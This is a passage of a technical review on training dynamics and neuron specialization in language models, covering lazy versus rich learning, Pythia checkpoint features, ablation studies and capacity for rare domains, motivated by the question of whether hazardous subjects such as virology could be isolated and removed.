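*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares α = 0.5 with α = 1. Their argument can be shown with a toy block that multiplies its input *h* by two weights, *F* = *W*₂*W*₁*h*. To keep the total change in *h* steady as the number of layers *L* grows, each weight has to change by about *L*^(α−1) per step.

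1. The part of the update that comes from changing one weight at a time is *L*^−α × *L*^(α−1) = *L*^−1. This is the linear part.
2. The part that comes from changing both weights together is *L*^−α × *L*^(2α−2) = *L*^(α−2).
3. The second part divided by the first is *L*^(α−1).

If α = 1, this ratio doesn't depend on depth. If α = 0.5, it is 1/√*L*, so at 64 layers the nonlinear part is an eighth of the linear part. Each block then learns almost like its linear approximation, even though the token vectors still change substantially.

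Dey and colleagues call the version with α = 1 CompleteP and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings), each with 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives the loss on held-out text for two shapes of the largest model, where lower is better:

| Scaling | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth factor | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
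| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

To match μP, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179. Lazy blocks may not have caused the difference, because CompleteP was also the only scaling for which the best learning rate stayed the same at every depth, and the deeper models under the other rules may have had poorly tuned settings. Dey and colleagues present their account of laziness as heuristic. The gaps in loss are also small, which suggests that models with partly lazy blocks can still learn a great deal.

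### Can attention become lazy?

An attention head scores how much one token should attend to another by multiplying the first token's query vector with the second token's key vector. If both vectors are random and have *n* coordinates of typical size 1, this product has a typical size of √*n*, so dividing it by *n* leaves a score of about 1/√*n*. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) confirms in simulations that such scores shrink to zero as the width grows, while scores divided by √*n* keep their spread. When all scores are zero, the head attends equally to every token. *Infinite attention* (2020) shows that, under one scaling, an infinitely wide attention layer does little more than average its inputs.

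This describes the head before training. Training can align queries with keys, and the product of two aligned vectors grows in proportion to *n*, so Dey and colleagues divide by the width to keep the score at an ordinary size. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) identified scalings in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* under which attention layers keep changing throughout training even at infinite width and depth. Attention therefore doesn't have to become lazy in large models if developers choose a suitable scaling.

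A layer can also be lazy in some heads and not in others. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) analyses a simple attention layer and describes a solution in which one head's weights specialize while the other heads' weights stay close to their random initial values. Specialization may therefore need feature learning in only a few units.

### Features in pretraining checkpoints

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. Researchers have used them to follow features directly, mostly in Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven points from before training began to the final step, 143,000. At each point they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite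 each token vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treated each direction as a feature and matched features between checkpoints if they were active on mostly the same tokens.

New features appeared about 40 times faster during the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, than afterwards. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of its 51 were present by step 1,000, when the loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. Roughly a third of them were already weakly active before training. This resembles laziness, since training partly selected features already present in the random initial weights.

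But the directions of these features changed a great deal later in training. When Stecher and colleagues reset the lasting features in the finished smaller model to their directions at step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 from switching the features off altogether. So the tokens that activate a feature settled early, but its effect on the model's predictions took most of training to develop, which could not happen in a network with fixed features.

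Some of the evidence is weaker. Stecher and colleagues trained their dictionaries separately at each checkpoint, so some apparent births and deaths of features may come from the method. They also switched off a similar number of other features, matched for how often they were active. This did no harm in the smaller model, but in the larger one it raised the loss by 0.24 nats, compared with 0.52 for the lasting features. Many of the lasting features handle things found in text on any subject, such as byte boundaries, word endings and phrases that connect sentences.

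A crosscoder avoids the problem of separate dictionaries by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features responded to particular tokens, whereas later ones responded to grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The features kept changing after the model's accuracy levelled off. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most features began to form around one point in training and that more complex ones came later. They describe a first phase in which the model learns statistics of the text and a second in which it learns features.

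*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a related test to the matrix that turns token vectors into predictions. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, a dictionary fitted to the final matrix describes early versions of that matrix poorly. This is weaker evidence of changing internal features than changes in activations, because a network can train its output layer without changing its hidden features.

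Most of the checkpoint evidence comes from models with at most a billion parameters, and none of it measures how well the first-order formula predicts the finished model's output. For much larger models, the argument that features change relies on the usefulness of pretraining, on scaling rules that keep features changing, and on the assumption that what happens in small transformers also happens in large ones. These reasons are good enough to treat the third condition as at least approximately met.

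### Why frequent skills come first

When features do change, a network may learn its skills one after another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied this in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using simple parity tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues, but with only one task per example. A control signal selects the task, and the network must find the parity of three hidden bits out of 32. Task *k* appears with frequency *p_k* proportional to 1/*k*^*s*.

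Their model assumes that the network already has a function *g_k* that solves each task and only has to learn its strength, which is the product of two weights, *a_k b_k*. If the right strength is 1 and it starts at a small value *r*₀, then after training time *T* it is

*a_k b_k* = 1 / (1 + (1/*r*₀ − 1) e^(−2η*p_k T*)),

where η is the learning rate. Each weight speeds up the growth of the other, so the strength stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and then levels off. The formula contains only the task's own frequency, so the tasks don't affect one another, and the time a task needs is proportional to 1/*p_k*. With five tasks and *s* = 1.6, this gives:

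| Task | Share of examples | Time needed, relative to task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 |

Nam and colleagues then trained a real two-layer network, which has to learn the functions itself. They slowed the model down by a factor of 22 to match a network trained on a single task. Without further adjustment, the model predicted roughly when a network trained on all five tasks would learn each one. The learning times in a small transformer also followed the predicted power of *k*.

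The S-shaped curves are typical of feature learning. *From Lazy to Rich* finds the same contrast in deep linear networks. Rich training learns the most prominent features first, in S-shaped steps, while lazy training approaches the solution exponentially and treats all features alike.

### Separate in time, shared in space

Skills learned at different times don't necessarily end up in different units. They do in Nam and colleagues' model, but only because the model gives each task its own pair of weights from the start. The real network needed about four neurons per task, and they note that it doesn't keep the tasks strictly apart. When there were only a few examples of a rare task, the network learned less from them than the model predicted, perhaps because it treated them as noise in the more frequent tasks.

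When a network learns a skill need not determine which neurons the skill uses. A neuron that learned to detect technical prose early in training could much later also become part of the network's knowledge of virology. Two equally frequent skills could develop at the same time in different neurons. In Michaud and colleagues' networks, some tasks stayed entangled even though they had no relevant input bits in common.

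The Pythia results also suggest that late features build on early ones. Two features were linked if they were active on many of the same tokens. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were linked to the lasting features, directly or through a chain of other features. These links don't show that the features share neurons, but they are hard to reconcile with a network that adds a self-contained part for each new subject.

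Language models may not even learn their features at separate times. When Chen and colleagues forced networks to compress many features into few dimensions, the networks learned them all at similar rates instead of one by one. If large models are in strong superposition, they may not learn a subject like virology at a distinct moment that researchers could look for in the checkpoints.

Feature learning is necessary for specialization but doesn't produce it by itself. Yang and Hu's definition requires only that activations change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the network grows. A neuron that starts out random can meet this definition by coming to respond only to virology, or equally to virology, cell biology and tax law. The outcome depends on the text and on which resources are scarce. Jarvis and colleagues' networks learned features under rich training, but they reused neurons across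 contexts because this lowered the loss fastest.

### Fine-tuning can be lazy even if pretraining is not

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so *w*₀ in the first-order formula now represents a network that already has useful features. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the formula describes fine-tuning in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Across 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often followed lazy dynamics when the task was posed as filling in a missing word. A lazy model can do well here because reweighting good features is often enough for a new task.

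Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that the linear description fails in some of Malladi and colleagues' results. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues made fine-tuning lazy on purpose by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖² to the loss, which keeps the weights *w* close to their starting values *w*₀. For the squared-error loss, they proved that the distance the weights move by time *t* is at most proportional to (1 − e^(−λ*t*))/λ, which stays below 1/λ however long training lasts. But with a very strong penalty, the model learned the new task less well.

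How lazy fine-tuning is may depend on choices developers made before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) solved a simple linear model exactly and found a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allowed a network to do some of both. They confirmed that the initial weights also matter in image networks and in small transformers trained on arithmetic, but did not test large language models.

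If fine-tuning is lazy, it is a poor way to add modularity to a finished model. It can stop a model from answering virology questions by giving less weight to the features behind the answers, but those features stay mixed with general biology. This could help explain why unlearned models often regain the removed knowledge quickly. A new module trained on top of the network has the same limitation, because deleting it would remove only what the module learned, not the virology already in the pretrained weights.

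Stronger intervention can still reorganize a network after its original training. Michaud and colleagues did this by applying a penalty to whole neurons. But their networks were small, and it is unclear how much general ability a large language model would lose if it were reorganized this way.

The limits of lazy training would also apply to an attacker who fine-tunes a model that has never seen virology. Brief fine-tuning could recombine the model's general biology features, but it couldn't create finer distinctions the model lacks, such as those between kinds of disease, which Rathi and Radford's filtered models represented poorly. This might be one reason filtering withstands relearning better than unlearning does. But the relearning experiments measured test scores and loss, so they don't show whether the attackers' training changed the features or only reweighted them.

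## How specialized are ordinary dense models, and does that change with size and training?

In a dense model, every neuron takes part in processing every token, and no router sends different subjects to different parts, so any specialization has to come from training alone. Researchers have good causal evidence that parts of these models specialize in language and grammar, but much weaker evidence that parts specialize in areas of knowledge.

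### Groups of neurons in T5

An early search for specialized neurons came from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. Their dense model was T5, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They looked for three functions: telling the senses of a word apart, recognizing true facts, and performing language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They broke these down into 576 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence uses a word in one sense or another, and scored every feed-forward neuron on each question:

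1. The model reads all the example sentences. The neuron's value for a sentence is its highest activation on any token.
2. The sentences are put in order, from the highest value to the lowest.
3. At each sentence where the answer is yes, Zhang and colleagues compute the share of "yes" sentences among those ranked so far. The average of these shares is the neuron's score.

If two of four sentences are "yes" and the neuron ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average to a score of 0.83. A neuron that ranks all the "yes" sentences above the others scores 1.

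For each question, Zhang and colleagues picked the best 1% of neurons in each layer. Two unrelated sets of this size would share about 1% of their neurons, as the sets in untrained networks did. After pretraining, sets for the same function overlapped far more than sets for different functions. But some neurons were good at both facts and language tasks.

They then sorted each layer's neurons into 16 modules, using an existing method that groups neurons by how their activity is related. This did not change the model's computation. They counted a module as specialized if it held more of a function's best neurons than chance would explain.

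| Function | Specialized modules, random grouping | Specialized modules, grouping by activity | Concentration of the function's neurons in those modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 2.0 times an even spread |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 2.7 times |
| Language tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% | 3.3 times |

Even random groups of neurons often passed the test for word senses, because neurons that are good at one word-sense question tend to be good at others, and the test assumes they aren't. The increase over random grouping is therefore more informative than the percentages, and it is largest for facts and language tasks.

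These findings are evidence of selectivity, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a causal test. They split the layers into 96 smaller modules and added random noise to the modules that scored best on four language tasks. Disrupting 10% of the modules in the last four layers, or about 3% of all modules, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Disrupting the same number of individually chosen neurons did less damage once the share exceeded 6%, which suggests that neurons in a module work together.

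However, performance also fell on five other language tasks that weren't used to choose the modules. These modules matter for language tasks in general, and the experiment doesn't show whether T5 could still tell word senses apart or recognize facts. The "facts" function is also much broader than a domain. It covers 39 types of fact, and a neuron that helps recognize them might do so for any subject.

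Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used such groups as experts. They split the feed-forward neurons in one or two late layers into 64 groups with similar input weights and let each token use only the 16 or 32 groups most likely to respond to it. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and left the feed-forward neurons unchanged.

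The gains were small but fairly consistent. Average scores on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, Llama-30B rose from 56.18% to 57.11%. Qiu and colleagues repeated the BERT and GPT-2 experiments three times but did not repeat the Llama experiments.

Splitting a model's neurons into groups only after fine-tuning brought no average gain. When Qiu and colleagues split them during fine-tuning and merged the groups afterwards, almost all of the gain remained. The groups therefore improved how the model learned, not how it used its neurons to answer. Qiu and colleagues think leaving out some neurons stops them from interfering with the new task. The gain would support the idea of functional groups only if random groups of the same size did worse. Their map of which tasks used which groups was also mixed,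 with one group active mainly on two tasks and another active on all eight.

### Units for language and grammar

Later studies ablated units directly. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the two. Each unit was a single entry of the token vector, measured after a given layer, rather than a feed-forward neuron. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, has 131,072 such units.

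Two grammar studies made similar comparisons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the top 1% of units for each of many grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) located 5,228 feed-forward neurons, out of 458,752, that were linked to parts of speech. All three compared the effect with ablating as many random units:

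| Study | Share ablated | Effect of ablating the selected units | Effect of ablating random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 1% | Score on a grammar test falls from 81.1% to 26.8% | Score falls to 80.6% |
| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | 1% | Performance falls by 7.61% on average | Performance falls by 1.68% |
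| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* | 1.1% | Predicted next word changes its part of speech in 41.2% of cases | Changes in 3.6% of cases |

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but it is hard to check whether ablating language units spares other functions. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails any task posed in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the language areas often leaves arithmetic intact. The models' language units did respond less to arithmetic and C++ code than to sentences, but this is again evidence of selectivity, not of what ablation spares.

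*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a different explanation for AlKhamissi and colleagues' result. A few "outlier" entries in the token vector have values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and even storing them imprecisely can ruin a model. If the search selected some of these entries, setting them to zero would badly damage the model whether or not they were related to language.

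The objection is not decisive, since AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a *t*-value, which divides the difference in activity by its variability. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 would therefore not raise its rank. But their results for Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, may reflect something like outliers. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units lowered the grammar score by less than a point, while ablating a random 1% lowered it by 14 points, averaged over three random draws. Probably at least one draw included a unit that the whole model depends on. Comparing language units with random units of similar activity would be a better control.

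Setting units to their average activity instead of zero also reduces this kind of accidental damage. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method in a test that comes closer to a double dissociation. It compared hierarchical grammar, in which a verb agrees with its subject however many words separate them, with artificial grammars whose rules depend on word order or position. In most models, ablating the units for one kind of grammar selectively affected that kind. The result held in English and Italian but only sometimes in Japanese.

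The evidence for units that serve language or grammar is fairly strong, but the units do not divide neatly by grammatical rule. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that several kinds of agreement depend on shared units. It also found no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon engaged the same units and how much ablating those units hurt performance, so here too consistent activity was a poor guide to causal importance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which imitates language disorders by damaging models, similarly describes language generation as densely entangled and distributed, yet vulnerable to very specific disruptions.

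### Mathematics, code and reasoning about other people

Mathematics is a better guide than grammar to what might happen with virology. It is closer to a domain, because only some text requires it, while almost every token requires grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for mathematics units by comparing activity on hard arithmetic, such as 151 + 192, and easy arithmetic, such as 7 + 15. They ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

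| Model | No ablation | "Mathematics" units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |

Phi-3.5-Mini appears to have units specialized for mathematics, but ablating random units hurt the Qwen model just as much as ablating the selected ones. Only three of the ten models showed the expected pattern. The search for units involved in theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) also succeeded in only some models.

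Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the search in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They added the least active units as a control. Ablating these units reduced performance on the mathematics problems significantly more than ablating the supposed mathematics units or random ones. Ablating the mathematics units also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, on all three benchmarks they used.

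This casts more doubt on the method than on specialization. The contrast between hard and easy sums may pick out units that respond to long numbers, and the social contrast uses only ten stories of each kind. Formal reasoning did look separate when Han and colleagues chose neurons by their causal effect.

However, closely related functions often share units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated theory-of-mind units in 20 models and found that these units also contributed to pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

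Michaud and colleagues tried to isolate Python in a small Llama model but found no distinct set of neurons for it. There is better evidence of specialized neurons for individual natural languages, such as the "Chinese" neurons described earlier. This fits the range theorem reasonably well, because web text covers the same topics in many languages. These ablation experiments don't compare neighbouring branches of one science, such as virology and cell biology.

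### What different tasks share

Ablating a few units shows whether they are necessary, but a function may also depend on units the search missed. Other parts of a network can compensate for a lost unit, which makes the unit look less important than it is. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses this "self-repair" to explain some of its ablation results.

Hanna and colleagues avoided part of the problem by looking for circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks, and connections between them that can still do a task when the experimenters corrupt everything else. They corrupt the rest by replacing its activity with activity from a slightly different input. For example, they might replace activity from "The keys on the cabinet", where the correct verb is "are", with activity from "The key on the cabinet", where it is "is".

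They score a circuit *C* by

*F* = (*m_C* − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀),

where *m* is the full model's performance, *m_C* is the performance with only the circuit intact, and *m*₀ is the performance with everything corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They accepted circuits that reached 0.85.

In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found circuits for five grammar and vocabulary tasks and five tasks that need reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. The circuits were small, from 0.71% of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about coloured objects. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.11. For two circuits of equal size, this means about a fifth of each circuit's connections are also in the other.

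Pairs of grammar and vocabulary tasks overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15, so there was no common language circuit. Closely related tasks overlapped much more. For example, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to need the same knowledge, and they had an overlap of 0.43. In Llama 3, simple arithmetic overlapped little with any other task, even the task of choosing a later year.

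Tasks can use the same parts of a model even when their circuits' connections overlap little. Every circuit in every model included all the feed-forward blocks, which formed a shared backbone from the early layers to the late ones. Removing the connections shared by all circuits reduced the circuits to half their size or less. A model therefore needs much of the same circuitry for each task, although the circuits can still use different neurons inside each block.

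Running one task's circuit on another task gave clearer signs of separation:

| Circuit and task | Median score |
|---|---|
| Two different grammar or vocabulary tasks | 0.11 |
| Two different reasoning, fact or situation tasks | 0.14 |
| One task from each group | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits made of single neurons separated the two groups more clearly, but the scores are so low that a circuit for one grammar task is nearly useless for most others. This looks more like many small circuits built on a common base than a few large specialized regions. Because of that base, ablating a whole feed-forward block would damage every task, so a developer who wants to delete a domain would have to find the right neurons inside the blocks.

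AlKhamissi and colleagues, Jamaa and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues did not retrain the models after disabling units. Their experiments therefore don't test removability.

### How specialization develops during training

To find out when specialization forms during training, Zhang and colleagues trained T5 from scratch and ranked its neurons and modules on each question at successive checkpoints. They compared each ranking with the one from the previous checkpoint, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation reached 0.9 for modules after about 15% of training and for individual neurons after about 75%.

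Part of this gap is expected, because an average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron. But random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the modules, so averaging can't explain all of it. However, Zhang and colleagues defined the modules using the final checkpoint and then applied them to earlier ones. Selecting neurons that were similar at the end may have favored neurons that were similar throughout training.

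Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer first builds a coarse division of labour and then refines the function of each neuron. The lasting features in the Pythia checkpoints developed similarly. A division that forms so early probably reflects broad differences between kinds of text rather than between specialist subjects, which a model learns later.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, trained on part of the Pile. They estimated the complexity of each head from how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in its weights:

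*λ* = *nβ* (average of ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w**)).

Here *w** are the trained weights, ℓ is the loss on *n* samples of text, and *β* is a constant that controls how large the changes to the weights are. The average is over slightly altered versions *w*, in which only one head's weights differ from *w**. If a head needs very precise weights to work, small changes raise the loss a lot and *λ* is high.

At first, all the heads had similar curves, but the curves diverged during training. Grouping them by shape reproduced the types that Wang and colleagues had identified from the heads' behaviour. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again, ended with low complexity, while heads that memorized common token sequences ended with higher complexity.

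Wang and colleagues also measured *λ* on computer code alone. The two induction heads had almost identical values on the full training text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablating that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by ablating the other were less like code. The first head is a rare example of a unit that became somewhat specialized in a domain through ordinary training, supported by evidence of both selectivity and causal effect.

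The specialization was only partial, and it was for a general skill. Code often repeats names and symbols, so a head that copies repeated patterns helps with it without storing knowledge specific to programming. The model was also tiny. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their complexity values are accurate in transformers, although they expect to have ranked the heads in the right order.

A head's function can also change during training. In the same model, some heads that helped to predict simple sequences partway through training had other roles by the end. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports something similar in larger models. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to" with the right name, here "Bob". Their overall method stayed the same even when the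 components that carried it out changed. Most circuits settled once the ability had emerged, but some still changed considerably late in training.

A developer therefore can't assume that the units that perform a function at one checkpoint will still perform it at the end of training. To delete a domain from a finished model, the developer would have to locate its units in that model or keep them in the same place throughout training, which ordinary pretraining does nothing to encourage.

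### Does specialization grow with model size?

Larger models could be more or less specialized than smaller ones. A larger model has more neurons and wider vectors, so more features could have their own units. But it also learns more features, including rare ones that may share units, and it can spread each function over more components.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* interprets its results as preliminary evidence that specialization increases with scale, because most of the models where ablation was not selective were smaller ones. These exceptions included a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but also Llama-2, and model families differ in training text and design as well as size. The paper also mentions the amount of training data as a possible cause.

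It is more informative to compare models from the same family. AlKhamissi and colleagues' results include three such pairs. The table shows how many points each model lost, on average over three language benchmarks, when they ablated its most language-selective units or random ones:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Top 0.125% of language units | Top 1% of language units | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
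| GPT-2 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma | 2 | 24.3 | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemma | 7 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 20.8 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 6.4 | 38.9 | 2.9 |

In every pair, ablating 0.125% of units hurt the larger model less. Ablating 1% hurt the larger Gemma and Llama models more than the smaller ones, but still hurt the larger GPT-2 model less. One explanation is that larger models spread language processing over more units, so a small ablation leaves enough of them intact. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* also found that circuits in larger models contain more components. But two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, and outlier entries may affect the results.

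The same percentage also covers more units in a larger model. One percent is 1,310 units in the smaller Llama 2 model and 2,048 in the larger one. If a function needed the same number of units at every size, it would take up a smaller share of a larger model, so ablating a fixed share would remove more than the function itself.

Jamaa and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, which could have been a useful series. However, their main comparisons combine all models, and their method of finding units failed the causal test. A better experiment would apply a single test to several sizes of a family such as Pythia, whose models differ in size but train on the same text:

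1. Choose pairs of domains that range from distant to close, such as French and Python at one end and virology and general biology at the other.
2. In each model, rank neurons by how much ablating them raises the loss on half of the passages from one domain, the target. Then ablate from 0.01% to 1% of them, and measure the damage on the other half and on the paired domain.
3. Divide the damage to each domain by the total amount that pretraining had lowered the loss on it. Otherwise, larger models would look more fragile simply because they have more knowledge to lose.
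4. Call the two results *T* for the target and *N* for its neighbour, and compute (*T* − *N*)/(*T* + *N*). This is 1 if only the target suffers and 0 if both suffer equally. Compare it with the result for random neurons that are about as active.
5. Retrain each damaged model on the target and count the tokens it needs to recover. Compare this with a model of the same size that never saw the domain.

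If the index rose with size for French and Python but stayed near zero for virology and general biology, larger models would be separating only the subjects that web text already keeps apart. If it rose for both pairs, and recovery took about as long as the original learning, scale alone would be producing removable parts. The second step could also show whether larger models store a domain in more neurons, because damage would then build up more slowly as more neurons were ablated.

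## Do rare domains get network capacity of their own?

Hazardous subjects make up a small share of web text, and their rarity could make specialization more or less likely. Training might dedicate a few neurons to a rare subject because the neurons used for ordinary text help little with it. Or it might dedicate none, because neurons lower the training loss more when used for ordinary text.

### Rare tokens, rare facts and rare subjects

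Researchers use "rare" for three things. A rare token, such as a fragment of an unusual surname, seldom appears in the text. A rare fact, such as the birth date of an obscure politician, may consist entirely of common tokens. A rare subject makes up a small share of the corpus but can fill millions of documents, which contain mostly ordinary words. Virology is mainly a rare subject, though it also includes rare facts and some rare tokens.

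Rare subjects appear in training data far more often than rare tokens do. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, over 200 billion training tokens, the vectors of the rarest tokens receive about a millionth of the training signal that those of common tokens do. A subject that makes up one token in 400 would contribute 500 million tokens to the same corpus. Much of the evidence on how rarity affects networks internally concerns tokens, so it applies only indirectly to a rare subject such as virology.

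### What a dedicated neuron has to save

Suppose, using invented numbers, that virology makes up one token in 400 and a network has one spare neuron. If the neuron is used for common text, it lowers the loss by 0.001 nats on half of all tokens, or 0.0005 nats per token averaged over the corpus. If it is used only for virology and lowers the loss by *g* nats on each virology token, the average reduction is *g*/400. Using the neuron only for virology therefore reduces the average loss more only if *g* is more than 0.2 nats, which is 200 times the reduction on each token the neuron helps with in common text.

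Lowering the loss on a token by 0.2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.22, for example from 40% to 49%. One neuron would have to do this on every virology token, although many of them are words like "the" and "was". If it helped with only one virology token in ten, it would have to lower the loss by 2 nats each time, enough to raise a probability from 10% to 74%. That is plausible for a neuron that supplies a particular name, but not for one that slightly improves predictions across the whole subject.

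The threshold for a rare domain to get its own neuron falls as the network grows. Once many neurons handle common text, another one might reduce the loss by only 0.0001 nats per token on half of all tokens. A virology neuron would then need to reduce the loss by only 0.02 nats per virology token to be as useful. This fits the filtering experiments, in which larger models learned more of what can be learned only from the domain's own text.

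The neuron could also serve virology and an unrelated subject. Let football also make up one token in 400, and let the neuron save 0.12 nats per token on either subject:

| What the neuron serves | Share of tokens it helps with | Saving on each (nats) | Average saving over the corpus (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Virology only | 1/400 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
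| Football only | 1/400 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| Virology and football | 1/200 | 0.12, minus interference | 0.0006, minus interference |

Neither subject reduces the loss enough to justify a neuron alone, but together they do, as long as interference adds less than 0.02 nats per token of the two subjects. Sharing can be better even when one subject would justify the neuron alone. If the neuron saved 0.3 nats on virology, adding football would still lower the loss further unless interference added more than 0.06 nats per token. Interference adds little loss when the subjects rarely appear together, which is also when infrequent features overlap in the toy model of superposition. Frequency therefore affects whether a subject gets any capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that the capacity is exclusive.

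A more general calculation allows for diminishing returns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapt a model that Ari Brill proposed for neural networks in 2024. Function *i* is needed on a fraction *p_i* of the data, and giving it *n_i* units of capacity leaves a loss of *n_i*^−β whenever it is needed. The best division of a fixed total follows in three steps:

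1. One more unit for function *i* lowers the average loss by about β*p_i n_i*^−(1+β).
2. In the best division this saving is the same for every function, since otherwise moving a unit would lower the loss.
3. Therefore *n_i* is proportional to *p_i*^(1/(1+β)).

If β = 1, virology, at one token in 400, gets 1/20 as many units as a function that every token needs. If β = 0.5, it gets about 1/54 as many. Both fractions are far larger than 1/400, so this model predicts that a rare subject receives more capacity than its share of the text. But the model assumes that each unit serves only one function, so it can't predict whether functions would share units. Gradient descent also need not reach the best division of units.

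### Neurons for rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons with an unusually strong effect on rare tokens. They took 25,088 tokens of web text, kept those in the less frequent half and removed any that were not correctly spelled English words. For each neuron in the last feed-forward layer, they fixed the activation at its average value and measured how much the loss on each token changed. They ignored the direction of the change, so a neuron could rank highly whether fixing its activation raised or lowered the loss.

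The neurons fell into three groups when ranked by this influence. In the plotted example, the top 1.7% formed a plateau, with more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. Roughly the next 11% followed a power law, in which influence falls by a constant factor each time the rank doubles. The remaining 87.4% had almost no influence. The plateau was absent early in training and grew gradually.

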